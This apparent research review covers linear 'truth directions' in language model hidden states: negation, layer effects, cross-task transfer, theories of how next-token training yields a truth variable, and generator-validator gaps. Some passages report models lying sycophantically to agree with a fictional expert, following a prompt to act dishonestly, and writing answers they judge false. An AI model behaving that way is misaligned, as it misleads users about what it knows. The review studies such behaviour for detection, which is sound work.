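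The product of truth value and polarity, τp, is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The polarity-sensitive direction t_P could therefore reflect whether the model associates Paris with France, whether or not the sentence is negated. It would then be related to statement probability, which also follows such associations.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several model families, including Google's Gemma 2 27B. They also found them for sentences joined by "and" or "or" and for sentences in German. *Social Priors* (2026) used their method on Qwen3-32B, with affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations. Across 15 models, the resulting direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements. At a cut-off that allowed only 1% false positives, it typically detected half of the positive cases, so it would miss many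 statements if used as a cautious fact-checker.

### How the direction changes between layers

Poulis and colleagues show that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scores false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This failure disappears in the middle layers.

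The two-direction account fits this pattern. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explains more, and t_P's share is shrinking. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-direction account describes a transition inside the model.

They also conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone couldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones, because they all have the same polarity. An association between the city and the country would separate them and produce the same reversal. Middle layers would then combine this association with the negation to produce something closer to truth.

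This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed in layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well after the transition should have ended. Their older model, more varied statements or nonlinear probes could have contributed to the failure. Haller and colleagues got good results by retraining a nonlinear probe on negated statements, which suggests that the earlier probes failed because of what they had learned, not because the hidden states lacked the information.

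### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

A probe that handles negation may still fail when a statement takes more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks with the same kinds of labels, from single facts about cities to arithmetic with three operations. In one task, a statement is true if exactly two cities in a list are in a given country. A model can check a list of only Paris and Marseille without counting, but it has to keep count when the list is Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund.

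A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely above chance. Most of the drop had already occurred at three cities. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on the same task. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

Poulis and colleagues reason that the model must be able to do the harder counting task, since a probe trained on that task does fairly well, scoring 0.82. The score shows that something related to the label can be decoded from the hidden states, but they didn't check whether the model itself could answer the questions. If it often miscounts, its hidden states may contain only a rough guess. At layer 25, the learned direction also explains only 17% of the variation in those states for single facts about cities and about 1% for the five-city task.

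Other transfers were surprisingly good. At the same layer, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, including negated and combined ones. The probe's training data contained no cities, so this result can't be explained by a cue found only in the wording of city statements.

Instructions also changed the direction. In the layers where factual probes work, the direction for a bare city statement was almost orthogonal to the one for the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Directions from differently worded instructions were close to one another. With the question but without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. A meaningless prefix followed later by "Answer:" also shifted it, though less. Much of the change therefore seems to depend on the model being about to answer.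 In that position, a probe may partly detect the answer the model is preparing to give, rather than an evaluation it makes whenever it processes a statement.

### Familiar statements and invented places

Most of these experiments apply an existing probe to a new kind of statement. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the misspelt and reordered statements, so the decline they found was not just due to probes failing on statements unlike their training data. They compared the size of the decline across ten models, using more than 2,000 probes.

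Larger models were not reliably better. With nonlinear probes, the decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and gentlest for Gemma-3 4B, but the models' own true-or-false answers were slightly more robust in larger models. The probe result may reflect how much harder it is to fit a probe to longer hidden states, as well as a difference in what the models represent. A representation of truth that depends on familiar spelling would be less general than the term "truth direction" suggests.

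Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether one direction can be enough even for simple sentences. Their datasets contain true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They label the last group "neither" because a model can't have learned whether such a claim is true. They test 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about places, medicines and word meanings.

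The method also does not assume that the information is at the final token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing to judge true or false before "Latvia". The method uses every token and learns which ones are informative. It trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and combines their outputs into three probabilities. The combined probe transferred to new topics better than ordinary probes trained with only the labels true and false.

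The directions for "true" and "false" did not point in opposite directions, as they would, with a cosine similarity of −1, if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. Together they effectively occupied 1.93 independent directions out of a possible 2. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

But the "neither" statements could produce this result by themselves. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented places at (0, 3), where the first number measures truth and the second measures unfamiliarity. The direction to the true statements from the average of the other two groups is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are at right angles, even though truth and falsehood are opposites on the first axis. The result is good evidence that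 a probe needs to allow for unfamiliar names, but weaker evidence that representing truth itself takes two dimensions.

### One general feature or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions, some more general than others. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: about 1,200 each of definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, and 4,000 short descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Linear probes trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others.

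This is evidence for a shared feature, but the ethical examples make it less clear that the feature is truth. "I told the jury the correct information" counts as a positive example because the behaviour is ethical, and no fact makes the sentence true. A probe that transfers between sentences like this and ones like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" may detect something broader than truth, such as whether a statement is acceptable or expected. A language model also wrote the other four sets, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may contain surface cues.

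They then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a fictional expert had stated an opinion. They counted an answer as a lie if the model changed it to agree with the expert. For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they violated the instruction. Probes trained on the five original kinds of statement had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these sets. A probe trained on the dishonest-role set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the original statements.

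A single probe trained on all the sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists even when probes trained on one set fail to find it, but they suggest that their general directions may be combinations of narrow ones. A linear probe can combine directions in this way. Suppose true and false statements about cities differ only along (1, 0), and true and false statements about sums differ only along (0, 1). A probe using the direction (1, 1) classifies both, although the two topics share no feature.

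Because of how the dishonest-role set is labeled, a joint probe that does well on every set must mark a true statement as honest in an ordinary context and as a lie when the prompt asks for dishonesty. The statement is equally true in both contexts, so the probe's direction can't simply represent truth. It is closer to representing whether the statement fits what the context calls for.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare their directions using

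cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly, with R² = 0.98, while ordinary cosine similarity managed 0.56. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works well on those data and another gives similar scores, the other should work too. The close fit is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't identify the property that the probes detect.

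In a stronger test, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of statement, then trained new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still scored perfectly on their own data but transferred to only some of the other kinds. If all five kinds had relied on a single direction, erasing it would have made the new probes fail too. The remaining narrow directions could encode different forms of truth or wording specific to each dataset. Testing them on independently written statements of the same kind would help to distinguish these explanations.

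A correlate of truth, such as association or polarity, explains the early-layer reversals well, but it doesn't easily explain why a probe trained on sums works on negated city statements in later layers. A single general feature doesn't easily explain the results on counting, instructions and erasure. The evidence best fits a fairly general feature for simple factual claims in middle and later layers, alongside narrower features that depend on the task or context. Nobody has yet shown that the general feature represents truth rather than, for example, whether a claim is widely accepted in texts.

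Later training can change these relationships. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore represent something different in a later version.

All of these models are openly available, because outside researchers need access to hidden states to train probes. Poulis and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the limits they found hold for larger models or for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model could write down how many of the five cities are in Germany, and a probe at the end of that text might then succeed where theirs failed. But that success could come from comparing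 the claim with the written number, so a researcher would also have to replace the number with a wrong one and check whether the probe's classifications matched the wrong count or the correct one.

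## How next-token training can produce a latent truth variable

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text without truth labels, so it isn't obvious why the model's hidden states should separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two arguments that hidden states can't do this. Emily Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argues that a system that only models which words tend to follow other words can't be sensitive to whether those words are true.

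Levinstein and Herrmann reply that both arguments rest on a confusion between a system's goal and the means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still benefits from accurate beliefs about companies. Likewise, tracking which statements are true may help a model to predict the next token. They don't claim that it must. In some situations accurate beliefs bring little benefit, and theorists have modelled cases in which a creature does better by misperceiving its situation or by forming no beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore consider the question largely empirical. Their argument removes an objection, but it doesn't show whether, or how much, tracking truth helps a model to predict ordinary text.

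If a model tracked truth to predict text, truth would be a *latent variable*, an unstated quantity that the model infers from the text and uses to predict what follows. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a biased coin. Someone who sees only the results of past tosses can estimate the bias and use the estimate to predict the next toss.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason why next-token training could produce a latent truth variable. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can give "flat" a higher probability and so predict the text better.

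### How much a truth variable saves

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the benefit in an artificial world where every training sequence has the form

x y x′ y′.

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "The capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden variable T equals 1 with probability ρ, in which case both attributes in the sequence are correct. Otherwise T equals 0, and both attributes are random draws from the |A| possible attributes.

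Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but makes no use of the first pair when it predicts y′. The best it can do is to assign these probabilities:

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

P(y′ = a) = (1 − ρ)/|A| for each wrong attribute a.

Its average loss is the entropy of this distribution. When there are many possible attributes, that is approximately

L(without T) ≈ H2(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log2 |A|,

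where H2(ρ) is the entropy of an event with probability ρ. The first term is the cost of not using T. The second is the cost of the random attributes, which no model can predict.

A second model infers T from the first pair. This is easy once it has memorised the facts, because a random y matches g(x) only once in |A| times. If the first pair is correct, the model predicts g(x′) with near certainty and has almost no loss. If the first pair is wrong, it spreads its probability evenly over all attributes, and its loss is log2 |A|. On average,

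L(with T) ≈ (1 − ρ) log2 |A|.

The difference is H2(ρ), so inferring T saves 1 bit per prediction of y′ when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

At ρ = 0.99, about four fifths of the saving comes from the rare false sequences. In each of those, the model without T gives the attribute that appears a probability about 100 times too low, so it loses log2 100, or about 6.6 bits. In each true sequence, it loses only about 0.015 bits. A model trained on mostly accurate text would thus gain much more from T on an unusual passage than on a typical one.

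The saving also depends on how closely the two truth values are related. If each pair had its own truth value, T₁ and T₂, the saving would be the mutual information between them, I(T₁; T₂). When the two always agree, this equals H2(ρ). When half of all statements are true and the two values agree in 75% of sequences, it is 0.19 bits. When the two values are independent, the saving is zero no matter how many falsehoods the text contains, because detecting one false statement would not help predict whether the next one is true.

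### Clustering in news articles

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether falsehoods cluster in real text using MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled the factuality of every event mentioned. The analysis covered 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles. Annotators had labelled 2.09% of these mentions "certain-false". If certain-false mentions occurred independently, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.090%, about twice as high. The rate of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

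This effect is small in absolute terms. With these figures, one mention's label carries about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always agreed. But a model could combine evidence from many statements, and falsehoods probably cluster more on the open web, which contains both encyclopaedias and conspiracy sites.

A more serious problem is that labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a planned strike did not take place contains a "certain-false" event but makes no false statement. The clustering may therefore show only that some articles discuss more things that didn't happen, which is weak evidence that false claims appear near other false claims. The hypothesis is plausible mainly because some writers are more reliable than others.

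### A circuit that compares a statement with memory

The calculation shows what a model could gain from a truth variable, but not how training would produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer. In this toy model, attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far, and training adjusts only one matrix, which transforms each token's vector before the averaging.

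After training, the matrix treats subjects and attributes in opposite ways. For a subject, such as "The capital city of France", it adds the recalled attribute, "Paris", and subtracts a marker for the subject. For a stated attribute, it subtracts that attribute and adds a marker for the subject to which it belongs. The combined contribution of a subject x and a stated attribute y is

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_{g⁻¹(y)} + β₁u_{g(x)} − β₂u_y.

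The e vectors mark subjects, the u vectors mark attributes as possible outputs, and the coefficients are positive numbers. If the text contains "Paris", the recalled Paris and the stated Paris fully or partly cancel, as do the two markers for France. If it contains "Rome", nothing cancels. A false pair therefore has a longer vector than a true one, and their squared lengths differ by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

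Normalisation lets a linear probe detect this difference in length. Transformers repeatedly rescale hidden states to a standard length, so a short vector grows relative to a long one. In a simplified case where all four coefficients equal 1, the hidden state at y consists of a marker for the token, a marker for its position, and half of ζ. For a true pair, ζ is zero and the squared length is 2, so rescaling to length 1 reduces the position marker from 1 to 0.71. For a false pair, the squared length is 3, and the position marker falls to 0.58. A probe can therefore separate true from false by the size of the position marker, even though position is unrelated to truth. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the two at that token.

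The same rescaling affects what the model predicts next. At x′, the model's hidden state includes the recalled attribute g(x′). After a true pair, normalisation leaves this component relatively large, so the model predicts the correct attribute with more confidence. After a false pair, the component is smaller. The attribute recalled for the first subject also remains, because nothing cancelled it, and it gets the same score as g(x′). The prediction is therefore much flatter.

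This small circuit shows that a model trained only to predict the next token, without truth labels, can contain a quantity that tracks whether a statement is true. A probe can decode this quantity, and it also affects the next token. Both steps of the inference from classification to generation therefore hold here, but the example doesn't show whether they hold in a large language model.

### Memorisation first, truth encoding later

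Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a model of this kind in full, including its attention and token vectors, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model memorised the facts, predicting the correct attribute in more than 99% of the true sequences. It also gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in the false sequences, where that was a bad prediction. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair.

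The order makes sense, since a model has to store a fact before it can compare a statement with it. The delay is also unsurprising, because at ρ = 0.99 the average saving is only 0.08 bits. Higher values of ρ delayed the truth encoding further, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999.

When the training data contained no falsehoods (ρ = 1), the fully trained model never separated true sequences from false ones, but the simpler model with fixed attention did. The fully trained model probably failed because its attention could change. When every sequence is true, the first pair doesn't help predict y′, so the model learns to ignore it, and the information needed for a comparison never reaches the later token. Exposure to some falsehoods may therefore help a model develop a truth variable.

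In the first phase, this model completed true sequences almost perfectly for thousands of batches, while linear probes detected no truth encoding in it. It recalled and output the attribute that went with the subject. Accurate generation therefore doesn't require a separate state that marks statements as true or false.

The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues used English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, paired statements that were either both true or both false, and trained small transformers with up to nine layers on these pairs. After training, probes separated true from false almost perfectly. However, each model learned only one relation, such as where people work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on mixed subjects yields one truth variable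 that applies to all of them, as researchers claim a truth direction does.

Evidence from a larger model is less clear. Pythia-6.9B is a language model trained on web text, and its developers published copies from many stages of training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave these copies a factual statement to complete after other statements that were either all true or all false, and trained a probe to detect which kind had come before.

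| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The model's predictions also became less certain after false context than after true context, and this difference grew during training. But memorisation and truth encoding developed together, without a long delay between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model kept encountering new facts. They also found no sign that normalisation created the separation, which emerged gradually over many layers, so the toy circuit may not be the one that Pythia uses. They present that circuit as one possible mechanism and expect that others exist.

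### False context in Llama-3-8B

If existing models infer the truthfulness of a passage, false statements in it should make them less likely to complete the next statement correctly, regardless of the details of the circuit. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B with statements about which language a person speaks. They measured the probability of the correct answer's first token after several true or several false statements of the same type.

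The correct answer's probability fell by a factor of 4.55 when two false sentences preceded it instead of two true ones. For example, a probability of 60% after two true sentences would fall to about 13% after two false ones.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the statements were all of one type. After reading two sentences that pair a person with the wrong language, a model could continue that pattern without any general estimate of truthfulness. A stronger test would put false statements about another subject, such as chemistry, before the statement about language. If the correct language still became less likely, the variable would have to be more general than a rule about names and languages.

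Ravfogel and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the model's middle and final layers. At layer 11, they added the vector

α(μ_T − μ_F)

to every token's hidden state, where μ_T and μ_F are the average hidden states for true and false statements and α is 3. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The result connects a direction found by classification with what the model outputs, which probing alone can't do, although an edit of this kind may change more than truth.

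### The persona hypothesis

In Joshi and colleagues' earlier persona hypothesis, the latent variable is a property of the writer. No source is reliable about everything, so learning about each source separately would not lead a model to connect a truthful statement about vaccines with a truthful one about economics. But if reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, the model can group them into a single persona.

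Joshi and colleagues tested their question-only probe on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. The probe predicted whether Alpaca would answer TruthfulQA questions truthfully with a weighted F1 score of about 65%. This score combines precision and recall for both labels. The probe did better when it was given more of the question, and it beat guessing in five of the six largest topic categories.

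Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. But some TruthfulQA questions are more likely than others to prompt a common mistake, and a probe that picked out the questions Alpaca tends to get wrong would predict untruthful answers without detecting a persona. The predictions were also far from reliable. Joshi and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 70%, while always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right about 61% of the time.

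In a second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. The questions were factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't teach a model anything about climate. They also tried fine-tuning on untruthful answers, and on ordinary question-answering data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The last column of the table covers 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

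| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (rated by a model) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (rated by people) | Truthful on BIG-bench (rated by people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The controls show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise from 39% to 74%, but learning to say "no" more often might explain part of it. True answers in TruthfulQA often reject the question's assumption, so this habit could improve a model's score on unseen questions, and neither control dataset would teach it. Joshi and colleagues added the second benchmark because of this problem. Training on truthful answers raised the score on that benchmark by only about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points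 on each score. Training on untruthful answers lowered it by much more. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a general switch towards untruthfulness than for one towards truth.

The third test used the small arithmetic models, in which each equation begins with the name of a reliable or unreliable agent. Joshi and colleagues added new agents and left one operator out of those agents' training equations. When the training data contained a cluster of agents who were reliable on every operator, the models extended a new agent's reliability to the missing operator. Another set of models was trained on data that also included the correct interpretation of every operator, but each original agent was reliable on a different set of operators, so there was no such cluster. Those models tended to give the false answer for the most reliable new agent, because the original agent most similar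 to it was unreliable on the missing operator.

Joshi and colleagues then used probes to find out what these models compute before they answer. From the hidden state at the equals sign, one probe recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time, and another recovered the false answer 79% to 96% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48% and 25%. Both answers could be decoded whether or not the agent was reliable. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both and then outputs the one that fits the persona. This would help explain why a fifth of the fine-tuning data worked as well as four fifths, since training would only have to change which answer the model outputs. But the probes show only that both answers can be decoded. To confirm the selection step, a researcher would have to change the persona state and check whether the output switched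 from one answer to the other.

The two explanations differ in what the model uses as evidence. The arithmetic models can infer from a name how reliable an equation is. Ravfogel and colleagues removed names and style from their artificial data, so their model could infer T only by checking a statement against what it had memorised. Real text contains both kinds of evidence. If a passage's style already shows that its writer is unreliable, checking its statements can remove only the uncertainty that remains.

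### Truth about the passage

In both explanations, the inferred variable describes a passage or a speaker, so we can infer only a limited amount from it about how a model writes. The toy circuit compares a statement already in the text with a stored fact. It can't do this for the next statement, which doesn't exist yet, so it can only adjust how much a recalled fact influences the next word.

After false text, that adjustment lowers the probability of a true continuation. In the artificial world, falsehoods are random, so the model becomes uncertain, but real falsehoods follow patterns. Someone who denies the moon landing is more likely to call the Earth flat than to call it a cube, so predicting well can require predicting a particular falsehood. A model that used a truth variable this way would satisfy the causal definition of generation conditioned on truth, because changing the variable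 would change the text in the expected way. It would still write falsehoods, partly because the variable correctly marked the earlier text as false.

This also complicates the comparison with belief. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that researchers first work out which latent variables a model uses and then ask whether any of them can be true or false. A variable that represents whether the writer is reliable can be wrong about the writer, but it isn't a judgement about where Paris is. Checking a stated attribute against a recalled one comes closer to such a judgement, since the result depends on a particular claim.

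### Frequency, consistency and truth

The circuit compares a statement with what the model has memorized, not with the world. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute in their simplified world as the one that occurs most often with its subject. If most texts said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same circuit would store "Sydney" and classify "Canberra" as false. The variable would then track majority opinion, and it would help predict text for the same reason.

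One might hope that truth has some advantage beyond frequency. Correct answers to mathematical problems follow from common rules, whereas mistakes are often haphazard, so a model may find the correct answers easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers on problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

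share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)].

The sum covers every wrong solution the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. The smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. These shares were below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, so the models had no preference for the true rule over a consistent false one.

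Comparing the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the training data would have given 77.6% for random errors in the largest model. This makes the preference look much stronger than it is, because the model divides the probability of an error among many possible wrong answers. Other studies that compare one true answer with one false answer could have the same problem.

One false rule was an exception to the main pattern. When the rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem, the models slightly favored the correct solution, choosing it 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no established explanation for this. Two experiments meant to show that models favor truth because it is easier to compress also failed to show it. The models were small and the problems mathematical, so the findings apply to large language models only by analogy. They suggest that next-token training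 can filter out some haphazard errors but does little to filter out falsehoods that are as regular as the truth, as many misconceptions and ideologies are.

### Separating claims from facts in the training data

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, wants to change the training data so that a model has to represent the truth of a claim separately from the fact that somebody made it. The truth co-occurrence variable combines the two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting most text as "someone wrote X", with its source and date, and reserving "X is true" for things such as proofs and direct measurements. Whenever the data contain "someone wrote X", the model would also have to estimate the probability of "X is true" as a possible explanation of why the person wrote it. Users could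 then ask about X itself instead of asking for a likely human continuation. The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm. It also assumes that true explanations will tend to prevail because one fact can explain what many sources wrote. That assumption needs testing, because a widespread misconception can also explain what many sources wrote. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio concedes that a variable labelled "X is true" could come to stand for something else during training.

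## When a model classifies correctly and generates falsely

A model can write a statement that it labels false when asked to judge it. It can also answer incorrectly even though a probe finds the correct answer in the hidden states that led to its response. Neither would happen if a truth-tracking state always governed what the model writes. The first case is a gap between two behaviours, and the second is a gap between a state and a behaviour. Neither gap implies the other. For example, a model may correctly reject its own answer using information that appears in its hidden states only when it reads the judging prompt. A probe applied while the model was writing would not have detected that information.

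### Comparing answers with verdicts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but called "7+8=15" false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce *generator-validator consistency*, the agreement between a model's answer and its judgment of whether that answer is correct.

For some tasks, Li and colleagues told the model to write either a correct or an incorrect answer and then to judge it, and counted the pair as consistent if the verdict matched the instruction. For others, the model chose between two options in random order, such as its own "correct" and "misleading" answers to a trivia question. They used these designs because a model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent if it were only asked to confirm its own answers. With these designs, a model that ignored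 the content of the answers would score about 50%. The table shows the consistency rates they measured in June 2023.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Changing a sum to reach a target | 62.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Following a persona despite a conflicting task | 52.0% | 79.6% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
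| Trivia questions | 95.3% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Average | 75.8% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 59.9% |

Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, on harmful questions. GPT-4's average is what a model would score if it were consistent on 52% of the items and guessed on the rest. But this average overstates how much GPT-4's generation and classification conflict about facts. GPT-4 was over 95% consistent on trivia, the task closest to factual truth, and its lowest score came from a task about whether a text suits a persona.

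A consistency rate also doesn't show whether the answer or the verdict was wrong. In the ChatGPT example, the answer was right and the verdict was wrong. A model that wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia and then judged that statement true would count as consistent, despite being wrong both times. Only cases with a false answer and a correct verdict show that a model writes what it can recognise as false, and the published rates mix these cases with others.

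*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) concerns the opposite gap. It proposes that generative models, unlike people, can produce impressive output without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with language and images supported this, although the results varied by task. A model's score as a judge is therefore not an upper limit on how well it writes.

### Why a model can write what it would reject

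Writing an answer and judging one can take different amounts of work. One of Li and colleagues' tasks asks the model to change a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. To write an answer, the model has to find a change that works, such as replacing the 4 with 1. To judge the proposal 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, it only has to calculate the total, 61, and compare it with 52.

A similar difference can arise with factual statements, because a model can compare a statement with a stored fact only once the statement is complete. The model's verdict on a statement also depends on its tendency to say "yes" or "no", which doesn't affect how it writes an essay.

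Li and colleagues improved both behaviours by fine-tuning Alpaca-30B only on answers and verdicts that agreed, without using correctness labels. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, the quality of the answers improved by 16%, and the verdicts became 6.3% more accurate. This suggests that errors in the answers and verdicts are partly independent, so agreement between them is a sign of correctness.

### Word frequency and uncertainty

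Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard, under which the scores a model gives as generator and as validator should correlate across all candidate answers, including those it would rarely write. They found a large gap between the two sets of scores on question answering, word meanings and next-word prediction. A training method based on rankings narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average.

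However, a model can have good reasons to give two correct answers different probabilities. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but people write the first much more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how the scores should be related. They imagine an agent that is unsure which answers are correct, but writes only answers that it takes to be correct. Let p_V(y) be its probability that answer y is correct, and p_G(y) the probability that it writes y. Then

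p_G(y) = p_V(y) · P(choose y | y taken to be correct).

The second factor depends on how common the answer is and how many other correct answers there are. If someone asks the same agent for a wrong answer, the probability that it writes y is

p_G′(y) = [1 − p_V(y)] · P(choose y | y taken to be wrong).

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

p_V(y) / [1 − p_V(y)] = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] · r,

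where r is the probability of choosing y as a wrong answer divided by the probability of choosing it as a correct one. If frequency affects both choices equally, r is 1 and the frequency cancels.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that helium is a noble gas and just as sure that oganesson is. When it takes them to be correct, it names helium 60% of the time and oganesson 0.1% of the time. It gives both the same verdict but writes "helium" 600 times as often. When r is 1, the ratio p_G/p_G′ is 99 for both gases, which matches the agent's odds of 99 to 1 that each is correct.

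Real models aren't agents of this kind, so Rodriguez and colleagues tested approximations. One takes an answer's log-probability with the question and subtracts its log-probability without the question. On prompts with detailed instructions, this raised the AUROC of Gemma-2-9b-it's generator scores from 0.575 to 0.810, and their correlation with its validator scores from 0.16 to 0.44. On Python exercises, tested with a larger Gemma model, the AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.729, but the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Subtracting the answer's log-probability under a prompt that asked for a wrong answer instead raised the correlation on these exercises from 0.34 to 0.39. Frequency therefore accounts for some of the gap, but a substantial part remains.

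Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that their corrected scores ranked answers in the same order as their verdicts. This raised the correlation to 0.63 on the instruction prompts and 0.76 on the Python exercises. But these tests used fixed sets of candidate answers, so they didn't show that the models wrote correct answers more often.

Uncertainty can also make a model contradict itself, even if it uses the same information to write answers and to judge them. Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer, and a model gives three candidates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first is the best answer to write, but the best verdict on whether it is correct is "no", because the model gives it a 60% chance of being wrong. If a model confidently writes an answer and then confidently rejects it, that is stronger evidence that it isn't using information it has.

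### Between the final state and the answer

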